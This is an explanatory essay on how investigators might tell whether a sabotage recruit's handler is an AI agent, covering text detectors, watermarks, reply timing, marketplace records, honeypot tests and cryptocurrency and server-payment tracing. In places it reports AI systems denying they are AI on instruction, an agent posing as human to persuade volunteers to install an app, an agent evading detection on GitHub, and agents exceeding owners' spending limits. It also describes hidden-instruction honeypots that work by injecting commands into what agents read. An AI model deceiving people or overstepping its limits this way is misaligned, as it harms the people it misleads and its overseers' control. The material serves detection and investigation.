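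A message of 25 tokens with 16 on the favoured side has almost the same share of favoured tokens, 64 per cent against 65. But the expected number is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so z = (16 − 12.5)/2.5 = 1.4. About one human message in nine would score that high or higher. Eight such messages together would be strong evidence, if they all carried the same watermark and the handler was not repeating the same few phrases.

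Watermarks are in commercial use. Google's version, SynthID-Text, uses a more elaborate method than the favoured-half method, and *Watermarking* (2026) says its evaluation included about 20 million live responses from Gemini. It also needs a long enough passage and some freedom in the choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) found that detection in prose improved as passages got longer, while detection in computer code stayed near chance at every length because code leaves the model little choice. Detection should also be near chance for a message that consists of an address and a time.

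Rewording and translation remove much of a watermark's signal. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports a scheme that caught nearly all unaltered texts after 200 tokens, at a 1 per cent false positive rate. It caught 54 per cent after paraphrasing, 52 per cent after translation into German and 30 per cent after translation into French. The other schemes in the comparison did worse after translation.

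The larger obstacle for police is that only the holder of the key can run the check, so they must send the messages to the provider and rely on its answer. A provider that stores records could also search them for the messages. If police ask ten providers and each check has a 1 per cent false positive rate, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one reports a watermark in text that a person wrote. Accuracy also depends on the detection method. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score like the one above instead of the trained detector that came with SynthID-Text, because that detector's accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text.

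Many models don't watermark their text. A person who runs an open-weight model controls the software that would add a watermark, and not all providers have adopted the technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* may change this among the larger companies. It covers text as well as images and sound, but signing it is voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text, which can't carry metadata as an image file can. A missing watermark will remain weak evidence that a human wrote a message.

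### How often a positive result is right

Even when a test is good, many of its positive results can be wrong if machine-written conversations are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, but suppose police arrest 1,000 recruits and a machine wrote the handler's messages in 20 of the cases. A test that catches 90 per cent of machine-written conversations, with a 1 per cent false positive rate, will flag 18 of those 20. It will also flag about 10 of the 980 conversations that a human wrote, so about 65 per cent of the roughly 28 positive results will be right.

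The answer depends heavily on both assumptions. With a 5 per cent false positive rate, the test would flag 49 human conversations, and a positive result would be right only 27 per cent of the time. If machines had written the messages in 200 of the 1,000 cases, the original test would be right about 96 per cent of the time. A positive result from the same software should therefore become more convincing if AI handlers become common. Ozaman did this calculation for one of the English-trained detectors. If machines wrote 5 per cent of the Kazakh texts, only 7 per cent of the detector's flags would be correct.

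Testing each message separately can also mislead. If a human wrote all 400 messages in a log, a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag about four of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that it would flag at least one. So if a prosecutor tells the court that software identified several machine-written messages in the chat, that is almost no evidence that a machine wrote any of them. And 1 per cent is optimistic for messages this short. At the 29 per cent rate that Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars at 10 tokens, the test would flag about 116 of the 400.

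The analyst can avoid most of this by deciding in advance which text to test, which detector to use, and what will count as a positive result. Small differences in these choices can change the results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for both GPTZero and Pangram when only an "AI" verdict counted as positive. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results also counted.

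### What courts accept

American federal courts have a framework for this sort of evidence, but little experience applying it to text detectors. Under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's Daubert decision, a judge considers whether a method can be tested by others, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate and is generally accepted by experts in the field. *86% fake*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, says lawyers could use the rule to challenge a commercial deepfake detector that produces a confidence score with no audit trail. Most commercial text detectors seem open to the same objection. Dellefave (2026), in *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, expects disputes over algorithms, training data and bias to affect what judges admit.

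A detector would probably need to meet the standard that courts have applied to software for analysing mixed DNA samples. *AI Takes the Stand* reports that federal appeal courts applied the Daubert factors to such programs, and that courts found them reliable where experts could compare the output with that of other programs and calculate the error rates. A text detector could meet that standard for 500-word English essays, but there may be no error rate to give the court for forty short messages in Lithuanian.

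The published decisions about text detectors mostly come from disputes between students and schools. In January 2026 a New York court ruled for a student whom Adelphi University had disciplined based on a detector's score. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court objected that the university had not considered the student's own evidence. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a lay summary, also lists two wins for schools and reports that every decision so far has depended on whether the process was fair. These decisions don't settle whether a criminal court would admit a detector's score. For now I expect such a score to be more useful for guiding an investigation than as evidence at trial.

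### Who decided what to say

A positive result from a sound test on a long enough text establishes that a model produced the words, but not who decided what they should say. A message telling a recruit to photograph a gate on Thursday might come from an autonomous agent pursuing its own plan, or from an officer in Moscow who typed a one-line order and left the wording to a chatbot. The message could be identical in both cases, so no test of the text can distinguish them.

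An officer who writes every message in Russian and uses a model only to translate could also test positive, though it is less clear how often this would happen. Ozaman ran four detectors on Kazakh translations of Russian web pages, more than half of them by a dedicated translation system and the rest by general-purpose models. The detectors flagged between 0.3 and 17 per cent of these translations. They flagged 5 to 8 per cent of human texts that an AI had only polished, although the best detector caught nearly all the text that familiar models had written from scratch. Kirichenko cites an earlier Russian study in which accuracy was similarly lower for machine translation (62 per cent) than for freely generated text (99 per cent). A watermark might detect such translations more reliably, because a translation by a watermarked model can carry the mark whoever wrote the original.

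A detector therefore responds mainly to how much of the wording a model chose, which doesn't show who chose the target. A negative result doesn't show this either, because detectors miss some machine-written text and an AI agent could hire a person to write the messages. However, an officer who translates with a model still has to sleep, and the times of the messages may reflect that.

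## Looking for automation in timing and behaviour

An analyst can plot every message the handler sent by date and hour of day to see when the handler sleeps. One person working alone usually leaves a blank band of several hours, whose position roughly indicates the time zone. Software doesn't need to sleep, so if messages fall at every hour over several weeks, either several people shared the account or a program ran it. A single unbroken run can be enough to rule out a person working alone. For instance, an AI coding agent called MJ Rathbun left a 59-hour record of activity.

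One recruit's chat often has too few messages for an analyst to detect automation from their timing. Handlers write mostly when recruits write, so a long gap may only mean that the recruit was asleep. If police have arrested several people whom the same account recruited, the analyst can convert their logs to one time zone and plot them on one chart.

### Replies that nobody could have typed

Suppose the recruit writes that a van has broken down in front of the gate and asks what to do. Six seconds later, the handler sends 180 words about the van, the gate and where to wait. A person typing 40 words a minute would need four and a half minutes to write that. *STAR* (2025), a paper on typing in augmented reality, cites averages of 36.2 words a minute on phones and 51.6 on desktop keyboards, with the fastest keyboard typists reaching 130. Even at 130 words a minute, the reply would take 83 seconds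 to type.

Nobody can have read the whole answer before it went out, either. Most adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so 180 words would take about 45 seconds to read. An officer may still have chosen the target and set up the conversation.

This reasoning holds only if nobody could have foreseen the question. A handler can save an answer to "how much do you pay?" and send it at once. The analyst should therefore look for answers that use a detail the recruit had only just supplied, and should check that the recruit hadn't mentioned the van ten minutes earlier. A person could also paste the question into a chatbot and copy the answer back, which would be hard to do in six seconds but easy in thirty.

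The same comparison works for every reply in the log. At 130 words a minute, each word takes about 0.46 seconds, so a reply that arrives in less than 0.46 seconds per word needs some explanation other than fresh typing. Short messages are of little use here too, because a person could easily type a ten-word reply in six seconds. The overall pattern may help more, since people generally take longer to type long replies than short ones. If sixty-word answers arrive as quickly as six-word ones, something other than typing probably sets the delay.

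Language models also take time to answer. In *Honeyval* (2026), a test of decoy web servers run by language models, even the fastest Gemini Flash models took more than three seconds to reply, and the median for GPT 5.4 Nano was 4.3 seconds. A six-second reply is therefore plausible for a model. A long answer that arrives in half a second looks more like saved text.

### Regular and irregular gaps

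Some agents run on a schedule, which can show in the gaps between their messages. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used these gaps to study Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to check the forum and decide whether to post.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. If an account posts every 240 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 24 minutes, the coefficient is 0.1. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting on its own schedule, and a value above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.

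The low values are fairly convincing evidence of automation, because hardly anyone posts every four hours, day and night, for a week. The high values are not convincing evidence of a human. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents on the same forum and found 99 of them irregular, with median gaps under four minutes, a pace it took as strong evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) explains that an agent might act off schedule because another user mentions it, a service limits its requests, or its owner's laptop shuts down. One agent in that paper, eudaemon_0, posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart.

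Li's main check on the method is also weaker than it looks. After a 44-hour shutdown of the forum, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. Li attributes this to the regular agents having to wait for their owners to log them back in. That is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which attributes a surge of regular posting after the restart to agents that needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators did.

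Most of the handler's messages in a recruit's chat are replies, so their timing partly reflects when the recruit wrote. Li left comments out of the calculation for a similar reason. The analyst should measure only the messages that the handler started, such as reminders and requests for news. A reminder at exactly nine o'clock every morning is good evidence of scheduling, but not of a language model, because any Telegram user can schedule a message.

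### What RentAHuman's records showed

The most detailed evidence on automated tasking comes from the marketplace RentAHuman, where the platform's records can be compared with what a worker sees. On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 postings then public, the earliest from 5 February. Each record included the text, the pay, the time of posting and an account identifier.

The identifier's prefix depends on how the account connected. There is one prefix for people using the website, one for programs using an API key, and one for connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. The marketplace's server appears to assign the prefix from the type of login, so a poster can't simply choose it. By this measure, 204 postings came through the website, 52 through API keys and 47 through MCP. The last two groups made up 99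 of the 303 postings, or 32.7 per cent. Mehta and Deshkumar call these programmatic channels and treat their share as a minimum, since some programs may have posted through the website.

They then looked for signs of automation. They sorted the postings from each type of channel by time and measured the gaps between them. The median gap was 240 seconds for the programmatic channels and 2,021 seconds, or about 34 minutes, for the website. In the programmatic channels, 41.8 per cent of consecutive postings came less than a minute apart, against 16.7 per cent on the website. The programmatic postings were heavily bunched, since 99 postings spread evenly over the two weeks would have come more than three hours apart.

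The five busiest accounts made 49 of the 99 programmatic postings, so they had a large effect on this result. One of them, connected through MCP, posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the display names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Another posted nine tasks with a median gap of 43 seconds. Nobody writes a new task every 28 seconds, but someone could paste in 20 prepared texts at that rate.

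Repeated wording was the second sign. Mehta and Deshkumar scored the similarity of two titles by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the total number of characters in both. Two 40-character titles with 30 matching characters score 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, they found 55 clusters of near-identical titles, including repeated requests from a single API key for phone checks or photographs. Police can run the same comparison on the job offers that different recruits received. A match suggests a common source, though that source may be a person using a template. A lack of matches means less than it used to, because a language model can write a new version for each recruit. Li found four Moltbook accounts, apparently run by one operator, that often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, yet their comments were more varied than the average account's.

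The third sign was where workers were told to send their results. Thirty-three postings, 13 of them from programmatic channels, contained web addresses. One system, GroundAssist, asked workers to telephone an organisation, in one case to confirm its opening hours, and send the answer to a given address. Some of its addresses led through a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Others began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who opened one would reach only their own device. Such an address works only for a program running on the machine that receives the results. It probably got into the posting because software wrote the text or because a developer forgot to replace a test setting.

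Workers saw almost none of this. The field that describes the poster read "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels. Of the other three, two read "other" and one read "founder". Police who relied on the recruit's screen would have seen the same misleading label.

Mehta and Deshkumar caution that a programmatic channel does not prove an autonomous AI made the posting, since a person may be using the API key or supervising the agent. They call their evidence that agents acted beyond their owners' intentions only suggestive. The sample also came from the site's first weeks. Postings from 5 to 9 February made up 57.1 per cent of it, and the programmatic share fell to 24.3 per cent after that.

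The labels have since become more varied, but not much more reliable. In YeckehZaare's sample from the end of May, 676 of 779 listings were labelled "human", 72 "agent" or "bot", and 31 "other". Users or the platform set these labels, and nothing in the public data can confirm them. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from people who run or use agents. In October a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site hired someone for $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

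### Testing a correspondent who is still answering

If the handler doesn't yet know about the arrest, police may be able to send it new questions and study the responses, as well as read old messages.

Asking the handler whether it is an AI is the simplest approach, but it is close to worthless. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found that one line of instructions was enough to make commercial models deny being AI. Asking which model it is doesn't help either. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations.

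Unexpected questions have worked better. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* asked about the weather, the time and recent news, and some tried to make the other party abandon its instructions. In *IMPersona* (2025), people who asked about current events or their partner's surroundings consistently identified the AI. One successful question was about the latest Super Bowl halftime show, which an agent with web search could now answer. Questions about surroundings are harder to interpret in a criminal case because a human handler may be lying about their location, and an officer in Moscow who claims to be a foreman in Gdańsk could also get the weather wrong.

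A stricter method is to embed an instruction that a language model is likely to follow and a simple program can't understand, then measure how long the response takes. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried this on hackers. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers, known as honeypots, and hid messages in them that asked any language model to enter a particular command. An ordinary attack script would ignore the request, and a person who complied would need several seconds to read it and type. The researchers' own test agents, running GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

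Both parts of the test are necessary. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the servers also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed alone would have flagged them as AI. One attacker followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight potential AI agents. At that volume, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about eight detections.

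Developers now train models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read, so a handler that doesn't react to them may still be an AI. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the agent do something revealing before it can proceed. One decoy withholds a password until the visitor writes a short record of a change to the system, and the wording of that record helps identify the model. The method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing was still useful evidence. Police might adapt this by using the recruit's account to ask a question that needs a long, specific answer. An analyst would then have a reply to time and a better sample of writing to test.

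If the handler is an agent that opens a web page under police control, its clicks may also help identify the model behind it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded 14 models as they browsed Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier to tell them apart, mostly from the timing of their actions. Its scores for individual models ranged from 45 to 96 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Random delays made the classifier much less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed recordings. However, a classifier trained with one kind of browsing software scored close to chance with another, and the method assumes that investigators already know the visitor is an AI.

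Long conversations cause errors too. *Contagious Fingerprints* tested services that claim to pass users' messages to a particular model. A standard check compared answers from the middle of a conversation with answers from new conversations. It wrongly rejected the genuine model in 55 to 100 per cent of repetitions, because earlier messages affect how a model answers. Police could face the same problem, since a handler's chat may be weeks old by the time they take it over.

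### When a live test is worth the risk

A live test makes most sense when police have already copied the chat, the handler is still expecting news, and the result would change what they do next, such as whether they send an urgent request to an AI provider before its records expire. If police already have a payment or a login that leads to a named person, the test probably adds too little to justify the risk.

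The main practical risk is losing the channel. A human handler who gets an odd question from an operative who normally just writes "ok" may delete the chat and warn others. Software can also flag a possible trap. The hacking agents in *Honeyval* repeatedly cited slow replies as evidence that a server was a decoy. Either kind of handler might also respond with a new task or offer the old one to somebody else, so police need a plan to protect the target before they send anything.

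In Britain, an officer who maintains a covert online relationship to obtain information generally needs authorisation as a covert human intelligence source. Elsewhere, the officer may need a judge's approval or the recruit's consent to use the account, and encouraging a new offence could give a defendant an entrapment argument.

Embedded instructions carry a further risk because an agent may do more than reply. Asking it to include a harmless word in its next message is unlikely to cause trouble, but an instruction that makes it open files or run a program could amount to unauthorised access to someone else's computer, possibly in another country. Pasquini and colleagues note that decoys that run code on an attacker's machine can count as hacking back, and say such methods are therefore not generally applicable. Investigators should agree the exact wording of any instruction with a prosecutor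 before sending it, and record when they took over the account so that nobody later mistakes their messages for the recruit's.

### Scripts, shifts and slow software

Many handlers that reply quickly don't use a language model. A recruiting bot on Telegram can follow a script that a person wrote in advance to greet hundreds of people at once, offer a menu of jobs, ask for a city and a photograph, and promise payment. It answers immediately at any hour and sends everyone the same text, so it fits nearly every pattern described so far. But it can't deal with the broken-down van. It will repeat the menu, ignore the question or pass the conversation to a person, and the log may show that handover as a sudden jump in reply times. Police who mistake such a bot for an AI may waste days asking AI providers for records that never existed, when the useful records are with the messaging company and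 whoever hosts the script.

People working from prepared text can look automated. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which workers befriend strangers online and then persuade them to make fake investments. Some described copying and pasting dialogues from a script. Workers ran many conversations at once, and several operators often shared the task of building one victim's trust. An account staffed this way could be active all night without automation. Shift work can sometimes be detected because spelling habits or typical delays change at the same hour each day.

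These operations also show that the middle case, in which a person uses AI to write messages, may be common. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, polish drafts and write replies from the chat history, and a few operations were testing ways for one worker to answer several victims at once. A handler with the same habits would send long, fluent answers faster than anyone could type them, even though a person was still reading the conversation.

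Timing can also make an AI look human. Gressel and colleagues built an AI agent to chat with volunteers for a week. It waited minutes before answering and went offline overnight, as a scammer would, so a chart of its messages would have shown an analyst a normal night's sleep. The 22 people who finished the study had each chatted with the agent and a human, and they believed both were human. When the agent asked them to install an app, 46 per cent did, compared with 18 per cent when the human asked. Software can also be slow unintentionally, for example when an agent wakes only every four hours or a busy provider makes it wait.

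A very fast answer to an unforeseeable question can rule out a person typing, but a slow answer could come from a person or a machine. Even a fast answer doesn't show who wanted the job done. Payment may offer a lead, since somebody had to pay for the software and the recruit expected to be paid.

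## Following the payments

Banks, card issuers and regulated cryptocurrency exchanges must check who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer", or KYC. To trace a recruit's pay, police work backwards from the recruit's account until they reach a firm that has made this check, then ask it for the customer's name.

### From the recruit's account to an identity check

Investigators may need only one request to trace a bank transfer, because the recruit's bank can see which account sent the money. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which draws on a workshop in Warsaw in November 2025, describes payments that went through the ordinary bank accounts of intermediaries. If the recruit found the job on a marketplace, the marketplace should have a record of which customer funded it. Goods and cash are harder to trace. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Lithuania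 in 2024 received a used car but not the promised €10,000.

Cryptocurrency is the most common way to pay saboteurs, according to RUSI, and it usually leaves a public record. Bitcoin's blockchain is a ledger that anyone can download. It lists every transaction with its time, amount, and the addresses that sent and received the money. An address is a string of letters and digits with no name attached. The investigator starts with the address where the recruit was paid and traces the money back to the address that sent it, then to the address that funded that one, and so on.

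Addresses that jointly fund one transaction are easy to group. They usually belong to the same wallet, because the software needed the secret key to each. Tracing companies also keep lists of addresses that belong to exchanges and other businesses. When the trail reaches an exchange, police send it the transaction's identifier and ask which customer made the withdrawal. The ledger doesn't show this, because an exchange pools its customers' money and records their individual balances in its own books.

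### The payments to Laken Pavan

Reuters reporters followed a trail like this from Laken Pavan, a Canadian 17-year-old whom Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) recruited in occupied Donetsk in the spring of 2024. In *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy*, Saito, Koper and colleagues took the wallet addresses from Polish court documents and asked two tracing firms, Global Ledger and Recoveris, to trace them. Pavan had met his handler, whom he knew as "Slon", in person. Because we already know the handler was human, the case is a fair test of how much tracing the payments alone can reveal.

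Pavan's wallet received about $130 in bitcoin on 20 May and more the next day, over $500 in all. The money came from two wallets that Pavan said were Slon's. Those two wallets had received a similar amount from two intermediary wallets. The intermediaries had received bitcoin worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from one large wallet, which handled more than $600 million in its first three years.

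Global Ledger's *Crypto Clues in the Teen Spy Case* traces the payments one step further, to a mining pool and a company that provides wallets to other businesses. A mining pool combines the computers of thousands of people and divides the new bitcoin they earn among them, so a payment from a pool reveals little about where the money began. Reuters could not establish who owned the large wallet.

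There were some signs of a Russian connection. Recoveris found that transfers out of the related wallets took place during Moscow business hours, and the large wallet had sent money to Garantex, a Russian exchange under American and EU sanctions. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's Cybercrime Bureau, told Reuters that such patterns were only a clue, like a knife at a crime scene that matches the type an adversary uses. He seems right to be cautious, because anyone working in Moscow would keep those hours, and the large wallet, which has moved $600 million, was probably used for much more than one teenager's hostel.

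An innocent payment can look just as suspicious. On 22 May, Pavan's wallet received about $74, supposedly from his mother. Global Ledger traced the money through more than 15 wallets to a crypto payment platform and offered two explanations. Someone else may have sent it and hidden its origin, or his mother may have used a payment service that moves customers' money through shared wallets. The second seems more likely to me, since Pavan had asked her for money while he was in Denmark. Global Ledger also treats splitting and pooling funds as signs of laundering, but legitimate payment companies do both.

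### Where the trail stops

Pavan's trail ended at a wallet with no known owner. Other trails end at a cash desk, where a customer hands over banknotes and the desk sends cryptocurrency from its own wallet. RUSI describes a case attributed to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in which three saboteurs each received about $1,000 from a single wallet. The payments were in USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. The money probably came from a broker in Ukraine who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. Such a broker may be the only person who can identify the customer, but may never have asked for a name.

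Informal cash desks often require little or no documentation, and one participant in RUSI's workshop knew of 15 on a single street in Toronto. A desk can change its wallet address in a few clicks, so a list of known addresses soon goes out of date. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* mentions other obstacles, including front companies, transfers from one blockchain to another, and Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides most of what Bitcoin makes public. Only some EU countries have well-developed expertise in tracing cryptocurrency payments.

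Still, handlers have often made little effort to hide their payments. RUSI found that neither Pavan's payers nor the GRU's used a mixer, a service that jumbles many people's coins to hide where each came from. It concludes that Russia puts speed and ease ahead of security for its agents. Repeated use of one broker's wallet could even help police find other recruits before they act. But authorities usually learn of a handler's wallet only after an arrest, so the address on the recruit's phone is valuable for other cases too.

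### How an AI agent gets money to spend

An AI handler could send the same bitcoin to the same recruit, but it would first need access to money, and the kind of access determines whose name police will find.

The easiest source of money is the user's own card. In April 2026 the payments company Stripe opened Link, its digital wallet, to agents. According to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, an agent can get a one-time card number or a payment token, backed by cards and bank accounts the user has saved. Stripe has since connected Link to Muse, Meta's personal agent. Each one-time card works only for the approved purchase, and the user has to approve the total in the chat. The card issuer then has a record in the user's name, and Stripe should have a record of the approval. A user who approved $200 for a stranger in another city will have to explain why, though the agent may have misdescribed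 the payment.

*Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol Gives AI Agents a Way to Spend Money* covers a protocol, or set of shared technical rules, that lets agents pay by card or stablecoin. Their payments appear in the seller's Stripe account like any other, so the seller may see nothing unusual. Police who want to know whether software made the payment should therefore ask Stripe as well as the seller.

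Other protocols try to record what the user wanted. One reason for creating them, according to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, was the problem of verifying that a user authorised a particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds: an intent mandate holds the user's original request to the agent, a cart mandate holds the merchant's offer and the user's approval of it, and a payment mandate passes the authorisation to the payment company.

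An intent mandate could be very valuable to police because it may be the nearest thing to a signed order, but they need to check who signed it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) says the signature can come from the user's credential or from a key belonging to a trusted agent provider. A provider's signature is weaker evidence that the user personally saw the terms.

Coinbase's x402 protocol leaves a more public but less informative record. An agent asks a website for something, and the website replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to move a stablecoin, usually USDC, and a company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain. The blockchain shows the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount, but no name.

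An investigator can easily mistake the facilitator for the payer, because the facilitator's address appears as the sender of the transaction. The payer is whoever signed the authorisation. A study by You et al. examined 26,653 authorisations on Coinbase's Base blockchain and found that 98.7 per cent were in a form that anyone holding the signature could have submitted. An investigator also can't tell from the ledger whether an agent was involved. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment is indistinguishable there from any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way.

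The seller's payment server and the facilitator may hold more detail. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment sends both of them the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason, all in plain text. Neither advertises how long it keeps this data, so police should ask for it early.

A handler would be more likely to use x402 to buy data or computing than to pay a recruit. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 85 per cent of them were either fictitious or stayed within a linked group of wallets, so large transaction counts are poor evidence that agents are buying much from strangers.

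An agent can also have its own wallet. Anyone can create one by generating a secret key, and a program can hold that key. If a wallet company holds the key for the agent, the company should be able to identify its customer. If the key exists only on the agent's computer, police may have to find the computer. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) lists the move from checking people's identities to checking agents' identities among the unsolved problems. In practice, police are looking for the person or company that supplied the money or controls the computer.

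### Agents that have paid people or asked for money

Agents have already paid people for work in the physical world. The ethereum.org page *AI agents* describes a social media campaign for murals in which an agent called Luna chose the winners and paid them from its own wallet on Base. The page calls this the first case of an AI hiring humans for cryptocurrency, although it was closer to a competition than a job. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* relays a more ordinary case from WIRED, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

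Agents have also looked for paid work. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes "Kai Gritun", an agent that opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to other people's software within two weeks. It then emailed software maintainers to offer paid consulting and said it accepted cryptocurrency. Apostol doesn't report that anyone paid. A paying customer might have known only a brand name and a wallet address, much as a recruit does.

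An agent that can earn money could cover its own costs. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes Automaton, an agent template from a project called Conway. The software checks its wallet as it works, spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway also sells servers and access to models for stablecoins, without requiring an account or an identity check. Bankless says it has yet to see whether this works at a meaningful scale. If it does, the same wallet could pay the recruit and cover the AI handler's computing costs.

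### The server bill

A person can run a recruit with a phone and some money, but an AI handler also needs a computer to run the model, which costs money every time the model writes. Once police know which wallet funded the recruit's pay, they can check its other payments for spending on computing.

Suppose police arrest a recruit on 14 May who received $200 in a stablecoin two days earlier. They find these transfers on the public ledger. (The example is invented and leaves out network fees.)

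| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An exchange | Address F | $900 |
| 4 March, 4 April, 4 May | Address F | Address C | $150 each time |
| 5 March, 5 April, 5 May | Address C | A server company | $149 each time |
| 12 May, 14:00 | Address F | Address B | $205 |
| 12 May, 14:40 | Address B | The recruit | $200 |

Tracing the payments back from the recruit leads to address B, then F, then the exchange. Tracing them forward from F leads to the server company. Police can now ask the exchange who withdrew $900 on 3 March, and ask the server company which account received credit for the three payments of $149. Even if identifying the exchange's customer leads no further, the server company may have a login record or a running machine.

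The strength of the link depends on the evidence that F is a private wallet. In the example, F has sent money to just two addresses, so one person or program probably controls it. Suppose instead that F belongs to an exchange with 50,000 customers, and that one customer in a hundred rents a server with cryptocurrency. About 500 customers would then share a funding source with the recruit's payment by coincidence. Ling and colleagues warn of a similar problem with companies that hold wallets for agents, because such a company may fund many users' agents from one central account. They argue that common funding alone never proves that one party controls the wallets.

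Police also need to know what the server was for. A machine that costs $149 a month could host a website or a scripted Telegram bot. It could also run an agent's software, but it is probably too small to run one of the larger models. If the agent was using a provider's model, there should be a separate bill for that use.

If that bill is on a card, the comparison is easier because card statements list merchants by name. A $20 chatbot subscription means very little, since so many people have one. Charges for API use are more informative, particularly if they began just before the recruitment and rose in the weeks when the handler sent the most messages. The agent may even have opened the cloud account itself. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that agents could create accounts with it, start paid subscriptions and buy web addresses on a user's behalf. daily.dev's *Agents can now create Cloudflare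 accounts, buy domains, and deploy* adds that Stripe vouches for the user's identity and that spending has a default limit of $100 a month. An account opened this way would therefore still lead investigators to a Stripe customer.

Reused payment details have exposed links between quite different activities before. TRM Labs' *Self-funding Extremism* reports that Task Force Rusich, a Russian paramilitary group, publicly shared a donation address on Telegram. The same address appeared in malware that stole cryptocurrency.

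In the invented case, F still has $245. If another $150 leaves on 4 June, that suggests the arrest has not stopped the operation, although an automatic payment would look the same. Issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address, and a freeze might shut down an agent that pays its own running costs, as Automaton does. A freeze might also warn a human handler, so police may prefer to watch the wallet first.

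Some AI handlers would leave no separate server bill. A model running on a computer its owner already has at home adds only to the electricity bill, and a company's agent may be a small part of a very large cloud bill. Some server companies may also refuse to help investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted* describes two hosting businesses in St Petersburg that allegedly rented servers to criminals and helped them evade the police. One of them had infrastructure in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, where investigators may be able to reach the machines without the company's cooperation.

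### When the name belongs to the wrong person

An exchange or card issuer can give police the correct name of an account holder who never contacted the recruit. The account holder may be a front who opened the account for a fee and passed the money on. RUSI's participants had watched such people unload tens of thousands of dollars in broad daylight without any identity check. The account holder may also be the victim of a stolen card or a hijacked account. Police can look for a fraud complaint, a login from an unfamiliar device, or a pattern of money arriving and leaving within minutes.

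With an AI agent, it is also possible that the account is genuine and that the user set up the agent and supplied the money, but had no idea the agent was paying for an arson attack. Clifford Chance's participants discussed a small version of this problem, in which a user sets a limit of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. They thought there was already evidence that AI systems test the boundaries of their instructions. A record of the user approving each payment would make ignorance harder to believe. But if the approval was for "site photographs, $200", the user may have known no more than the recruit did.

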